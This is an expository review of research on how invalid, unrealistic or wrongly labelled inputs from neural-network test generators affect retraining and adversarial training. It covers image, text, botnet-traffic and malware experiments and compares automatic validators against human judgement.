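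This experiment replaced correct labels with wrong ones, whereas retraining keeps the original examples. The middle of a class usually contains many genuine examples, so a generator would have to add a very large number of wrongly labeled inputs to outweigh them. Few genuine examples lie between classes, so 60 wrongly labeled pictures may be enough there. A generator's search is also likely to end between classes, because it stops as soon as the network's answer changes. Wrongly labeled inputs from a test generator are therefore probably most harmful near class boundaries, or wherever else genuine examples are rare.

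Keeping the correctly labelled original data in the training set helps. In *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, Im and Grigas (2023) proved that when the chance of a wrong label varies from input to input, no method can guarantee to learn the right answers from noisy examples alone without strong assumptions about the data. The unavoidable error is proportional to the average noise rate. Retraining on *D* ∪ *T* includes clean examples, but they give little protection in regions that *D* hardly covers. Fine-tuning on *T* alone includes none of these clean examples.

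### Pictures that look like nothing

No genuine images resemble an almost white square labelled "5". In the mixture formula, *p*(*x*) is close to zero there, so the added label determines the model's answer, but the wrong answer does no harm because users will never supply such a picture. Rolnick and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-10. Accuracy did not fall, however many randomly labelled pictures of pure noise they added. Randomly labelled photographs from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other classes, did about half as much harm as randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images.

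Unrecognisable inputs can still do damage in less direct ways, such as through shared features. A network uses the same weights for every input, so if it learns to associate large bright areas with "5", it may also become more confident that thickly written 8s are 5s. It would not learn such a rule from random labels, but it might from labels inherited from the seeds. For example, if all the seeds are 5s, as they were in Riccio and Tonella's study, every blank square gets the label "5".

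Unusual inputs can also distort the averages that batch normalisation uses, which is the problem AdvProp's separate layers address. *How Out-of-Distribution Data Hurts Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020) tested this on two crescent-shaped groups of points and some irrelevant ones. Irrelevant points close to the boundary usually did harm, while those far away did so only if the network used batch normalisation. The irrelevant points had no labels, so wrong labels could not have caused the damage. Fixing the normalisation in advance helps, but *Multidimensional Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) found that it does not remove the whole effect.

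A small network may also use up capacity memorising labels that follow no pattern, which leaves less for real digits. A large network has more capacity, so the same blank squares may not measurably harm it.

Inputs from outside the intended domain are not always harmful. *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) reports that on several image tasks, a few such examples reduced errors on the main task, but larger numbers increased them. An experiment that tests only one level of contamination could therefore miss the harm or exaggerate it.

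### Wrong labels in adversarial training

The small alterations used in adversarial training usually leave an image's original label correct. But the limit is on how much the pixels change, and a small change in pixels can change what the image shows. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020), changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5.

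Tramèr and colleagues looked for such changes systematically. For each of 100 MNIST images, their program searched for the closest training image of another digit, allowing small rotations and shifts. It then made the original more like that image without exceeding the permitted change. One member of the team also edited 50 images by hand. Forty people then classified the results, and the team counted a digit as changed if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. Pixel values ranged from 0 (black) to 1 (white). When each pixel could change by up to 0.3, a common limit for MNIST, the program changed the digit in 21% of cases. At a limit of 0.4, the program succeeded in 37% of cases and the human editor in 88%.

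The team then ran classifiers on the images that people now read as a different digit. The table shows how often each network's prediction matched the digit people saw.

| Permitted change | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network (limit 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| A few pixels, by any amount | 80% | 56% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.3 | 33% | 0% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.4 | 51% | 16% |

Only the middle row stays within the limit used to train the second network, and in that row the network never agreed with people. The samples were small, but the training objective rewards this behaviour. If the permitted changes can turn a picture of a 3 into a picture of a 5, adversarial training penalises the network for answering "5". Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks with increasing limits, and those trained with larger limits agreed with people less often.

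Even a mathematical guarantee of robustness did not prevent this. One network was proven to give the original label for 87% of the test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the program's 100 altered images at that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the hand-edited images, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof is correct, but it assumes the original label is still right even when the digit has changed.

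Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal the problem, because MNIST's digits are tidy and centred, and few look like these altered ones. Adding small rotations and shifts to the pixel changes used in training made networks agree with people more often, but when the permitted pixel changes were large, those networks still did worse than an ordinary network.

The same thing happens with colour photographs at a much smaller limit. Bartoldson and colleagues used the standard limit for CIFAR-10, 8 brightness levels out of 255. In 39% of the 727 images they judged invalid, the network and most of the people gave the same answer, which the benchmark counted as wrong. One of these images started as a horse but now looked like another animal, to people as well as to the network. Removing the invalid images raised the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. All three judges belonged to the research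 team, so the exact count is uncertain.

These images came from a test attack stronger than the one used in training. The team also showed one image from the training attack, which looked like a cross between a horse and a dog, but did not count how many others were invalid. Some alterations are much less likely to make an image invalid. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), geometric patterns laid over photographs fooled several networks, while six people still named the object more than 93% of the time at every level of difficulty. The researchers chose those photographs at random, not because they had fooled a network.

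Altering an image can also make its label partly wrong. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021) considers an image that people would call a horse 90% of the time after the attack, but that training still treats as certainly a horse. If every training image becomes this ambiguous, the effect is like having 10% wrong labels. The paper's theory predicts more label noise when larger alterations are allowed and when the original images are less clear.

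They link this to robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images improves at first and then falls as adversarial training continues. To test this, they attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, stored the results with their inherited labels, and used ordinary training to fit a network to this fixed set. The network clearly overfitted when the alterations were fairly large, but it did not overfit on images with random noise, even when the noise was much stronger. A stored set of attacked images resembles the set *T* used in retraining, so the same problem could arise there. But attacks differ from random noise in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that wrong labels caused the overfitting.

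Adversarial training may also magnify the harm from labels that were wrong from the start. *FrameShield* (2025), which trains networks to spot unusual events in video, argues that the attack exaggerates the features that conflict with a wrong label, while training keeps enforcing that label. A single wrong label then affects every permitted alteration of the picture, not just the original. The argument concerns training on automatically labelled video, and the effect may be weaker elsewhere.

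### Accuracy lost when every label is right

A fall in clean accuracy after robust training is not proof of invalid inputs. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue that robustness can cost accuracy even when every label is correct. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) gives a version of their example with numbers. The label *y* is either +1 or −1. One strong feature, *x*<sub>0</sub>, equals the label 90% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. There are also *d* weak features. Each is a small multiple of the label plus its own normally distributed random noise, *z<sub>i</sub>*, which averages zero:

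$$x_i=\frac{10}{\sqrt d}\,y+z_i$$

If *d* = 10,000, each weak feature has a mean of only 0.1 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 1, so on its own it predicts the label barely better than a coin toss. The average of all 10,000 features has the same mean but a standard deviation of only 0.01. Its mean is therefore ten standard deviations from zero, and a classifier that uses this average is almost never wrong.

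If an attacker now shifts every feature by 0.2 against the label, the weak features average 0.1 in the wrong direction, and the classifier that relied on them is almost always wrong. The strong feature, *x*<sub>0</sub>, keeps its sign, so a classifier that uses it alone is still right 90% of the time. Robustness to this attack therefore lowers clean accuracy by about ten points, although no label changed.

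Measurements on real networks are consistent with this. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models and fitted a curve relating a model's accuracy to the size of attack needed to change its answers. On that curve, the attack needed for a model with 80% accuracy is about a third as large as for one with 60% accuracy. A comparison of different models cannot show that accuracy itself caused the weakness.

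Critics dispute that making a classifier robust must reduce its accuracy. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) explains that their argument depends on how far apart the classes are. If any two images of different classes differ by more than twice the permitted alteration, a classifier can give every permitted alteration of an image the same label as the original without conflict, and so be both accurate and robust. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues from measurements of standard image collections that their classes are far enough apart for typical attacks, which suggests that current training methods cause the loss of accuracy.

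The separation argument covers only the images in a collection. Two training images can be far apart even when people already see a change of class in an image between them that is not in the collection. Tramèr and colleagues point out that this gap lets a network fit the MNIST labels perfectly and still be too insensitive to real changes. The critics are probably right that accuracy on the collected images need not suffer, but their argument does not show that labels stay correct throughout the permitted distance.

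Recent work still treats the loss of accuracy as a practical problem. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) attributes it to the network giving up shortcuts, which are correlations that help on the training data but fail when conditions change. Clean accuracy falls, though the network may become more reliable in use. *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that changing the labels during adversarial training improved the balance between accuracy and robustness, so unsuitable labels may account for some of the loss.

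Developers can separate the two causes by retraining one copy of the network on unchecked failures and another on the same number of failures whose labels people have confirmed. If both copies lose clean accuracy, something other than invalid inputs caused part of the loss. If the copy trained on unchecked failures loses more, that is evidence that the invalid inputs did damage, as long as the difference recurs over several runs and the two sets are otherwise alike.

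## What happened in experiments that added invalid inputs?

Several teams have each retrained one model on different sets of generated inputs, with invalid inputs much more likely in some sets than in others. Their experiments cover photographs, sentences, network traffic and malware. Some of the sets more likely to contain invalid inputs lowered accuracy, while others protected the model well even though no input in them could have occurred in use. None of the teams varied only the share of invalid inputs, so other differences between the sets may explain part of each result.

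### Photographs

*Provably Valid and Diverse Mutations of Real-World Media Data for DNN Testing* presents DeepWalk, a generator meant to change what a picture shows without changing its class, for example by making a standing dog lie down. DeepWalk uses a network that generates pictures of each class from lists of 120 numbers. It finds the list that best reproduces a seed image, changes the numbers, and generates a new picture from the changed list.

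The team compared DeepWalk with DeepTest, DeepHunter, TensorFuzz and DeepSmart. TensorFuzz adds random noise to an image, and DeepSmart alters one of nine regions at a time. All the tools used training images as seeds, so altered copies of test images could not leak into the retraining data.

Before counting failures, the team discarded images with impossible pixel values, below 0 or above 255. On ImageNet, the share of such images from the four older tools ranged from 41% (DeepTest) to 77% (DeepSmart). These images are easy to overlook because image software clips the values when it saves the file. The team then retrained a ResNet-50 with the remaining failures from each tool. The table shows its clean accuracy, averaged over five runs.

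| Source of the added failures | Added on ImageNet | ImageNet accuracy | Added on CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | – | 76.15% | – | 93.77% |
| DeepTest | 614 | 72.16% | 697 | 93.24% |
| DeepSmart | 3,963 | 72.90% | 283 | 93.73% |
| TensorFuzz | 783 | 78.32% | 40 | 93.83% |
| DeepHunter | 7,455 | 78.86% | 2,011 | 93.86% |
| DeepWalk, random subset | 7,000 | 80.75% | 2,000 | 93.96% |
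| DeepWalk, all | 19,679 | 83.28% | 4,073 | 94.07% |

The DeepWalk paper attributes the losses to corrupted images. DeepSmart can damage the object in a photograph, and DeepTest can rotate, shift or stretch the same image several times until it is hard to recognise. The labels inherited from the original images may then be wrong.

This is plausible, but the team did not have people check the labels. It used two automatic scores that ignore labels, so a clear picture of a cat would score the same if it were labeled "dog". The inception score is high when a standard network classifies the images confidently and finds many different classes among them. The Fréchet inception distance is low when the images have similar statistics to real photographs. DeepTest did worst on both. DeepSmart did slightly better than DeepHunter on both, but its images lowered ImageNet accuracy by 3.25 points, while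 DeepHunter's raised it by 2.71.

A bigger problem for the explanation is that so few images were added. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, so DeepTest's 614 failures would be 0.05% of the training data, or less than one image per class. It is unclear how much of ImageNet the paper used, because its list of datasets describes a sample of 100,000 images in 100 classes but its results refer to 1,000 classes. Even in the smaller sample, 614 images would be only 0.6%. On the usual 50,000 ImageNet test images, a fall of 3.99 points would mean about 2,000 more errors, or more than three for every image added. So few wrong labels are very unlikely to cause that many errors by themselves.

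The CIFAR-10 results make this even less likely. DeepTest's 697 failures amounted to 1.4% of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, a larger share than on ImageNet, but accuracy fell by only 0.53 points. If wrong labels were the main cause, the larger share should have done more harm, unless far fewer of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong.

Some of the gains are just as hard to explain. Retraining on TensorFuzz's 783 images raised ImageNet accuracy by more than two points. Retraining on all of DeepWalk's failing inputs brought the ResNet-50 to 83.28%, well above the 80.1% that Xie and colleagues got from a much deeper ResNet-200 with AdvProp.

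The retraining procedure must therefore account for part of these changes. The team used a pretrained ImageNet network from PyTorch, a software library, whereas its CIFAR-10 networks had already trained until more training no longer helped. If retraining used different settings or image sizes, or went through the added images far more often than the originals, accuracy could easily move by several points. The paper reports no control network retrained in the same way without added failures.

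Comparisons between tools are more informative, as long as the team used the same procedure for all of them. TensorFuzz and DeepTest supplied similar numbers of images, and the wrong answers covered a similar number of classes, yet the two retrained networks ended up six points apart. The results hardly varied between runs, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. DeepTest's images were probably worse training data, but the experiment cannot show whether the cause was wrong labels, unrecognisable pictures or heavy distortion.

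DeepWalk's advantage over DeepHunter also shrinks from 4.4 points to 1.9 when the two supply similar numbers of images. The paper treats the higher accuracy as evidence that DeepWalk's images are valid. But more varied images could have produced the same gain, and the paper reports that DeepWalk's failures were more varied.

### Failures unlike the training data

In *Cats are not fish*, Berend, Xie and colleagues (2020) separated failures that resemble the training data from those that do not, which they call out-of-distribution. Their study covered 451 experimental configurations, 42 networks and 1.2 million test inputs. In the best case, taking this difference into account when testing and retraining gave results 21.5% better than retraining that ignored it. That figure does not measure improvement over the original network.

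*Distribution Awareness for AI System Testing* (Berend, 2021), a shorter follow-up, describes how such a comparison works. Test generators applied eight kinds of change to training images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. A detector then scored how far each new image departed from the training data, and Berend called an image out-of-distribution if it scored higher than 99% of the training images. In one search on CIFAR-10, excluding out-of-distribution images removed 55% of the failures.

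Berend retrained each network on the original data plus 10,000 failures, chosen in one of three ways, and tested it on 2,000 other failures:

- Failures that resembled the training data gave 10.05% higher accuracy than randomly chosen ones.
- Out-of-distribution failures alone lowered accuracy by 54.62% on average.
- Randomly chosen failures served as the baseline.

The 54.62% fall in accuracy must be relative to another retrained network, because the original network got all 2,000 test images wrong and its accuracy on them could not fall. The result suggests that retraining on out-of-distribution failures repaired far fewer errors than retraining on other failures did. Berend did not report clean accuracy, which would show whether the out-of-distribution failures also harmed the network.

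Similarity between the training and test images could explain much of this. If the search that favoured familiar-looking images also supplied the 2,000 test failures, as one passage of the paper suggests, then the first network trained on images more like those in the test than the network trained on out-of-distribution failures did. Mintun and colleagues found that this kind of similarity strongly affects robustness even when every label is right.

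Like Dola and colleagues' validator, the detector may reject readable images, and no person looked at the ones it rejected. *DistXplore* (2023) criticises methods of this kind for leaving out unfamiliar inputs that may still be valid. The studies by Berend and colleagues and by Berend alone therefore support choosing failing inputs that resemble those expected in use, but they provide little evidence about the effect of wrong labels.

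### Sentences with the wrong label

Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so text generators produce many wrong-label inputs. In *AEON*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured how many and then retrained a network on them. They used four tools that alter sentences, mostly by replacing words, and tested networks on three tasks: judging whether a review is positive or negative, whether one statement follows from another, and whether two questions mean the same thing. The tools made 8,000 test inputs, and the networks' answers differed from the inherited labels on 3,262 of them.

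The team drew 500 of these failures at random, 100 from each of five datasets, and asked three people to judge each one. All the judges had a degree and spoke English as their first language. In 44% of cases, the majority's label differed from the inherited label. If that rate holds for all 3,262 failures, about 1,800 were genuine errors. The share of wrong labels among all 8,000 inputs is probably lower, because selecting failures raises that share.

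One tool changed "a frustrating patchwork" to "a sparkling patchwork" in a film review but kept the negative label. Another change replaced "powerful" with "terrible" but kept the positive label. Many tools try to prevent such mismatches by representing words or sentences as lists of numbers and rejecting a change if the new list is too far from the old one. But words with opposite meanings can have similar lists. In one language model, the lists for "accept" and "reject" have a similarity score of 0.846, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

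People judged that 71% of the 500 failures had changed in meaning, so at least 27% had changed in meaning but still had the right label. Whether a change matters depends on the task. If a review praises a film seen at home, changing "at home" to "at the cinema" leaves the review positive, but it changes the right answer if the task is to decide whether the writer went out to see the film. People also found 57% of the failures unnatural, often because of bad grammar. Only 15% read naturally and kept their meaning.

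To see how such failures affect retraining, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, on Rotten Tomatoes, a set of short film reviews. They generated failures from the whole training set and added a number equal to between 5% and 25% of its size. They chose the added failures at random for one series of networks, and for the other used those that AEON, their automatic validator, ranked highest for preserved meaning and natural wording. They then measured clean accuracy and the success rate of PWWS, an attack that replaces words with synonyms and was not one of the four tools.

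Adding a small number of randomly chosen failures to the training data raised accuracy and reduced the number of successful attacks, but adding more soon made both measures worse. At every size of added set, networks trained on ranked failures were more accurate and more resistant to PWWS attacks than those trained on randomly chosen ones.

The randomly chosen sets all came from the same pool, so they should have had about the same share of wrong labels, but the larger sets contained more wrong labels in total. If 44% of the added labels were wrong, wrong labels made up about 2% of all the training data with the smallest set and 9% with the largest. Most of the benefit from valid failures may have come with the smaller sets, while the damage from wrong labels may have kept growing with set size. The mixture formula predicts harm wherever wrong labels outnumbered genuine examples. A film review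 can only be positive or negative, so all the wrong labels for a given kind of sentence go to the same class.

This is the best evidence so far that adding too many unchecked failures can make retraining harm a network instead of improving it. It also shows that retraining can still help when some of the labels are wrong. But the ranking probably changed other things besides the share of wrong labels. It favours natural sentences, and sentences with a high score for preserved meaning also tend to differ less from their seeds. Either could make the ranked failures better training data even if the labels in both sets were equally reliable. The experiment covers one network and one dataset, and a different mixture of tools could change how many failures can be added before they do harm.

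### Misspellings, synonyms and film reviews

Unrealistic inputs are often easy to make. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether training on them can protect a model against attacks that could happen in practice. The experiments covered text, botnet traffic and malware.

For text, the unrealistic attack was DeepWordBug, which changes letters. It might turn "poorly executed comedy" into "pKorly executed comedy", which nobody would write but people can still recognise as a complaint. The realistic attacks were PWWS and TextFooler, which both replace words with synonyms. A spelling and grammar checker caught 87.4% of the successful DeepWordBug examples but only 7.31% of TextFooler's.

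The team trained each network for one epoch on ordinary text, then for four epochs on altered text. The table shows clean accuracy and robust accuracy against the two realistic attacks.

| Dataset | Trained on | Clean | Against TextFooler | Against PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | Ordinary text | 83.68% | 5.49% | 12.22% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | DeepWordBug | 83.40% | 9.34% | 19.57% |
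| Rotten Tomatoes | TextFooler | 80.49% | 17.72% | 27.51% |
| Offensive tweets | Ordinary text | 81.04% | 11.56% | 18.45% |
| Offensive tweets | DeepWordBug | 77.11% | 19.20% | 28.01% |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 78.47% | 43.21% | 44.95% |
| News topics | Ordinary text | 89.60% | 16.07% | 32.37% |
| News topics | DeepWordBug | 89.80% | 17.29% | 39.87% |
| News topics | TextFooler | 89.90% | 26.14% | 45.72% |

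PWWS gives the fairer comparison, because neither training set came from it. Against PWWS, training on misspelled words gave about a third to just over half of the gain from training on synonyms. Generating four times as many misspelled examples did not close the gap. Some of TextFooler's advantage probably comes from replacing words with synonyms, as PWWS does.

Clean accuracy barely changed on the news data, but it fell by 3.2 points on film reviews with TextFooler and by 3.9 points on tweets with DeepWordBug. Dyrmishi and colleagues nevertheless describe the effect on clean accuracy as negligible.

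The realistic examples may also include more wrong labels than the unrealistic ones, because a supposed synonym can change a sentence's meaning in a way that a misspelling does not. In the paper's example, TextFooler changes "poorly executed comedy" to "faintly executed comedy", which is less clearly negative. A spelling checker cannot detect such changes. Wrong labels could explain why TextFooler reduced clean accuracy more than DeepWordBug did on film reviews, though the opposite happened on tweets. The team did not ask people to label the altered sentences, so this explanation is untested.

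### Network traffic that could not exist

A botnet is a group of infected computers that someone controls remotely. A botnet detector is meant to recognise the group's traffic from a table of numbers, such as the bytes sent and the connections made. Many of these numbers depend on each other. If a computer makes ten connections and sends an average of 100 bytes in each, the total must be 1,000 bytes. An attack that changes each number separately can produce a record with the same connections and average but a total of 700 bytes, which is impossible in real traffic.

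Dyrmishi and colleagues used PGD as the unrealistic attack, and none of its examples met the known constraints. Their realistic attack was FENCE, which changes related numbers together, and all of its examples met the constraints. They used adversarial training to harden detectors against each attack, then used FENCE to disguise botnet traffic as normal traffic.

The table also gives each detector's ROC AUC on unaltered traffic, which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen botnet record as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing would give 50%.

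| Botnet | ROC AUC, ordinary training | ROC AUC, PGD | ROC AUC, FENCE | Accuracy under FENCE, ordinary training | Accuracy under FENCE, PGD or FENCE training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | 97.54% | 97.30% | 96.61% | 0% | 100% |
| Rbot | 63.52% | 63.52% | 59.64% | 84.85% | 100% |
| Virut | 79.96% | 78.75% | 71.91% | 70.84% | 100% |

Retraining on impossible records protected the detectors as well as retraining on realistic ones, and it reduced ordinary performance less. The smaller reduction may have little to do with realism. The team made the impossible records with PGD and stopped it as soon as an example fooled the detector, which kept the changes small. FENCE, which made the realistic records, usually changed them more.

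The score of 100% also calls for caution because the team attacked only botnet traffic, so a detector that classified everything as botnet traffic would get the same score. ROC AUC would not necessarily reveal such a change, because it depends only on how the detector ranks the records, not on its threshold for raising an alarm. The false alarm rates before and after training would have helped, especially for Rbot, where the original detector was not much better than guessing. Still, the result is strong evidence that impossible inputs can be useful in training.

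### Malware

The same approach failed almost completely for malware. The model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and it classified Windows programs using more than 24,000 features. The realistic attack, AIMED, edits a real malicious program and runs it in an isolated environment to check that it still works. This takes about 45 seconds per example, compared with 0.002 seconds for PGD, so a faster substitute would be very useful.

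The team also tried MoEvA2, an attack that searches for feature changes satisfying the known constraints, and U-MoEvA2, a version without those constraints. The team used each attack to make adversarial examples from 1,500 malicious programs and retrained the forest on the original data plus those examples.

| Added examples | Share that met the known constraints | Clean accuracy | Accuracy against AIMED |
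|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.60% | 76.25% |
| PGD | 0% | 90.60% | 76.83% |
| U-MoEvA2 | 2% | 90.71% | 75.35% |
| MoEvA2 | 100% | 90.60% | 75.75% |
| AIMED | 100% | 91.20% | 95.24% |

PGD's examples improved robustness by only 0.58 points, and increasing the number of examples from 1,500 to 6,000 made no difference for any of the three attacks that need less compute. The unrealistic examples barely helped, but they did not reduce accuracy on clean inputs.

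MoEvA2's examples all satisfied the constraints, but they did not help either. The forest retrained on them did slightly worse against AIMED than the original. The team still counts these examples as unrealistic, because meeting the constraints does not guarantee that a working program with those features exists. But if realism were a matter of degree, one would expect MoEvA2 to help more than PGD, and it did not.

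Two problems weaken the table's evidence that realistic examples work better. First, PGD needs gradients, which a random forest does not have, so the team attacked a substitute neural network. Some of PGD's examples may therefore not have been failures of the forest. Second, AIMED supplied both the training and the test examples in the last row. It changed 266 features in every example, so the forest may just have learned to recognise AIMED's edits.

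### Direction and aggressiveness

To explain why unrealistic examples helped in some cases and not in others, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared how the attacks moved an input. Each input is a list of numbers, either its features or, for text, the network's internal representation of the sentence. If *x* is the original, an unrealistic attack moves it by some amount **u** and a realistic one by **r**. Cosine similarity measures whether the two moves have the same direction:

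$$\cos(\mathbf u,\mathbf r)=\frac{\mathbf u\cdot\mathbf r}{\lVert\mathbf u\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf r\rVert}$$

A cosine similarity of 1 means that two moves are in the same direction, and 0 means that they are at right angles. With two features, for example, the moves (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 24/25, or 0.96.

Aggressiveness measures how far an attack moves the input. To compare datasets with different scales, the team divides this distance by the distance to the nearest genuine example that the model correctly puts in the class the attacker wants:

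$$\text{aggressiveness}=\frac{D(x,\hat x)}{D(x,x^{nn})}$$

Here *x̂* is the altered input and *x<sup>nn</sup>* is that nearest example. If the nearest harmless program is 10 units from a piece of malware and an attack moves the malware by 2 units, the attack's aggressiveness is 0.2.

| Data | Unrealistic attack | Cosine similarity | Aggressiveness, unrealistic | Aggressiveness, realistic | Protection from unrealistic examples |
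|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | DeepWordBug | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | Partial |
| Offensive tweets | DeepWordBug | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 | Partial |
| Neris | PGD | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 | Full |
| Rbot | PGD | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 | Full |
| Virut | PGD | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 | Full |
| Malware | PGD | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | Almost none |

Training on unrealistic examples gave some protection wherever the unrealistic attack moved inputs in nearly the same direction as the realistic one. For botnets, both attacks also made their largest changes to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443. For malware, PGD changed almost every feature slightly, while AIMED made large changes to a smaller group. These findings fit the earlier results on images, where gains carried over best when the added images resembled the test images.

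The two measures explain why malware differed from the other cases better than they explain why text differed from botnets. DeepWordBug closely matched TextFooler in both direction and aggressiveness but gave only partial protection, while PGD gave full protection even though it was only about a quarter as aggressive as FENCE on two of the botnets. The team suggests that text was only partly protected because DeepWordBug's examples were less varied. They formed tighter groups than TextFooler's in the network's internal representation, so they left more of the vulnerable region uncovered.

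AIMED's average aggressiveness of 42.26 may also be misleading. The paper lists its standard deviation as 0, while MoEvA2 has an average of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 629.34, a combination that is impossible for that many examples. If the two standard deviations were swapped, a few extreme cases probably dominate AIMED's average. Such cases could arise when a malicious program has almost the same features as a harmless one, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

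The training methods differed too. The text networks were fine-tuned, the botnet detectors were adversarially trained, and the malware forest learned from a fixed set of examples. With only three kinds of data, the effects of direction and aggressiveness cannot be separated from these differences. Direction and aggressiveness are useful as warning signs before retraining, but the study does not establish a threshold above which unrealistic examples will work.

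### Separating wrong labels from unrealism

The text and botnet results suggest that wrong labels and unrealism have different effects. Impossible traffic records and misspelled reviews kept their meaning and gave the model some protection, sometimes a great deal. Unrealistic malware examples wasted effort but did no measurable harm. Adding more failures did the clearest damage in Huang and colleagues' experiment, where people had found wrong labels on 44% of a sample of sentences. But many of the sentences were also unnatural, so it is unclear which problem caused the damage.

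An experiment that separates the two could start with several thousand failing sentences from one generator. People would give each sentence a label and rate how natural it is, and the researchers would keep only the sentences on which the judges agreed. They would then retrain copies of one network with equal numbers of added sentences:

| Copy | Added sentences | Labels used |
|---|---|---|
| A | Natural, but the right label has changed | Inherited, so wrong |
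| B | The same sentences as A | Chosen by people, so right |
| C | Unnatural, with the right label unchanged | Inherited, and right |
| D | Natural, with the right label unchanged | Inherited, and right |
| E | None, but the same number of training steps | – |

Copies A and B would learn from identical sentences, so any consistent difference between them would come from the labels. Copies C and D would both have correct labels, and if the researchers match them by seed and by the size of the change, they would differ mainly in how natural the sentences are. Comparing the other copies with copy E would show whether the added sentences do harm or just fail to help, which the photograph experiment did not determine.

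The researchers would need to repeat each run and try several amounts of added data, since Huang and colleagues found that a small amount can help and a larger amount from the same pool can hurt. They should also measure accuracy on clean data and on failures from a different generator, using labels that people have confirmed. Otherwise copy A could score well by learning the generator's mistakes.

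The same design would work for photographs if the researchers also compared a network retrained with unrecognisable pictures and their inherited labels against one retrained without them. They would need this comparison because people cannot relabel such pictures.

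## Can filtering, relabelling or better generation restore the benefit?

The simplest remedy for invalid failures is to remove them before retraining. People can do this well but slowly, so researchers have built automatic validators. Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Valid Test Input Generation with Distribution Awareness for Deep Neural Networks*, compared four validators with human judgement. They altered MNIST digits and driving images with DLFuzz, Sinvad and three versions of DeepXplore, then asked volunteers which results were valid. All four validators learn what is normal from the training images:

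- DAIV, the validator of Dola and colleagues, accepts images that a generative model can rebuild well.
- PixelCNN++ estimates how probable an image's pixels are.
- DeepKNN measures how far an image lies from similar training images in a network's internal representation.
- DeepSVDD encloses the training images in a sphere in that kind of representation and rejects whatever falls outside.

The validators' average accuracy ranged from 49%, for PixelCNN++ on MNIST, to 77%, for DeepSVDD on driving images. People judged 75% of the driving images valid, so accepting every image would have scored 75%, only two points below DeepSVDD. On MNIST, accepting every image would have scored 84%, while the best validator scored 72%.

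To predict the effect on retraining, developers need two separate rates. Let *r* be the share of invalid inputs that the validator rejects and *s* the share of valid inputs that it keeps. If contamination was *c* before filtering, it becomes

$$c'=\frac{c\,(1-r)}{c\,(1-r)+(1-c)\,s}$$

In the earlier example, 80 of the 125 failures were invalid and 45 were valid. A validator that classifies 77% of each kind correctly keeps about 18 invalid and 35 valid inputs. This reduces contamination from 64% to 35% but loses ten valid failures. The last two rows of the table apply rates calculated from Zhang and colleagues' results to the same 125 failures.

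| Validator | Invalid inputs kept | Valid inputs kept | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| Right 77% of the time on both kinds | 18 | 35 | 35% |
| DeepKNN, rates from MNIST | 42 | 35 | 55% |
| DeepSVDD, rates from driving images | 71 | 44 | 62% |

DeepSVDD had the highest accuracy in the study, but filtering with it would remove few images from this set. It accepted about 89% of the invalid driving images, including every one from Sinvad, which were too blurred to drive by. PixelCNN++ rejected three-quarters of Sinvad's images, but it also rejected all of DLFuzz's driving images, which people had judged valid. A validator that works for one generator can therefore be useless for another.

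None of these validators checks the label. A clear 7 that inherited the label "1" passes because it closely resembles the training images. Of Riccio and Tonella's house-number images, 62% of those kept by a perfect readability check would still have had the wrong label.

### Validators that learn from people

Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPNAQQAL*, trained a validator directly on human judgements. DeepNaqqal starts from a pretrained image network and replaces its final layers with new ones that classify inputs as valid or invalid. The team trained these layers on failing inputs from five generators, mostly the pictures that Riccio and Tonella had shown to people. The table gives agreement with human judgement. For the last column, the team tested on each generator's images after training only on images from the others.

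| Images | DeepNaqqal | Best of the other validators | GPT-5.1 | DeepNaqqal, new generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.0% | 83.4% | 78.2% | 96.0% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 85.9% | 79.2% | 75.2% | 81.9% |
| ImageNet | 96.1% | 94.7% | 92.2% | 92.9% |

Here too, it is hard to do better than accepting every picture. People judged about 96% of these MNIST pictures and 81% of the house numbers valid, so accepting everything would have matched their judgments almost exactly as often as DeepNaqqal did on new generators. On Sinvad's house numbers, DeepNaqqal scored 82.6%, while three older validators scored 90.5%, about what they would have scored by accepting every picture.

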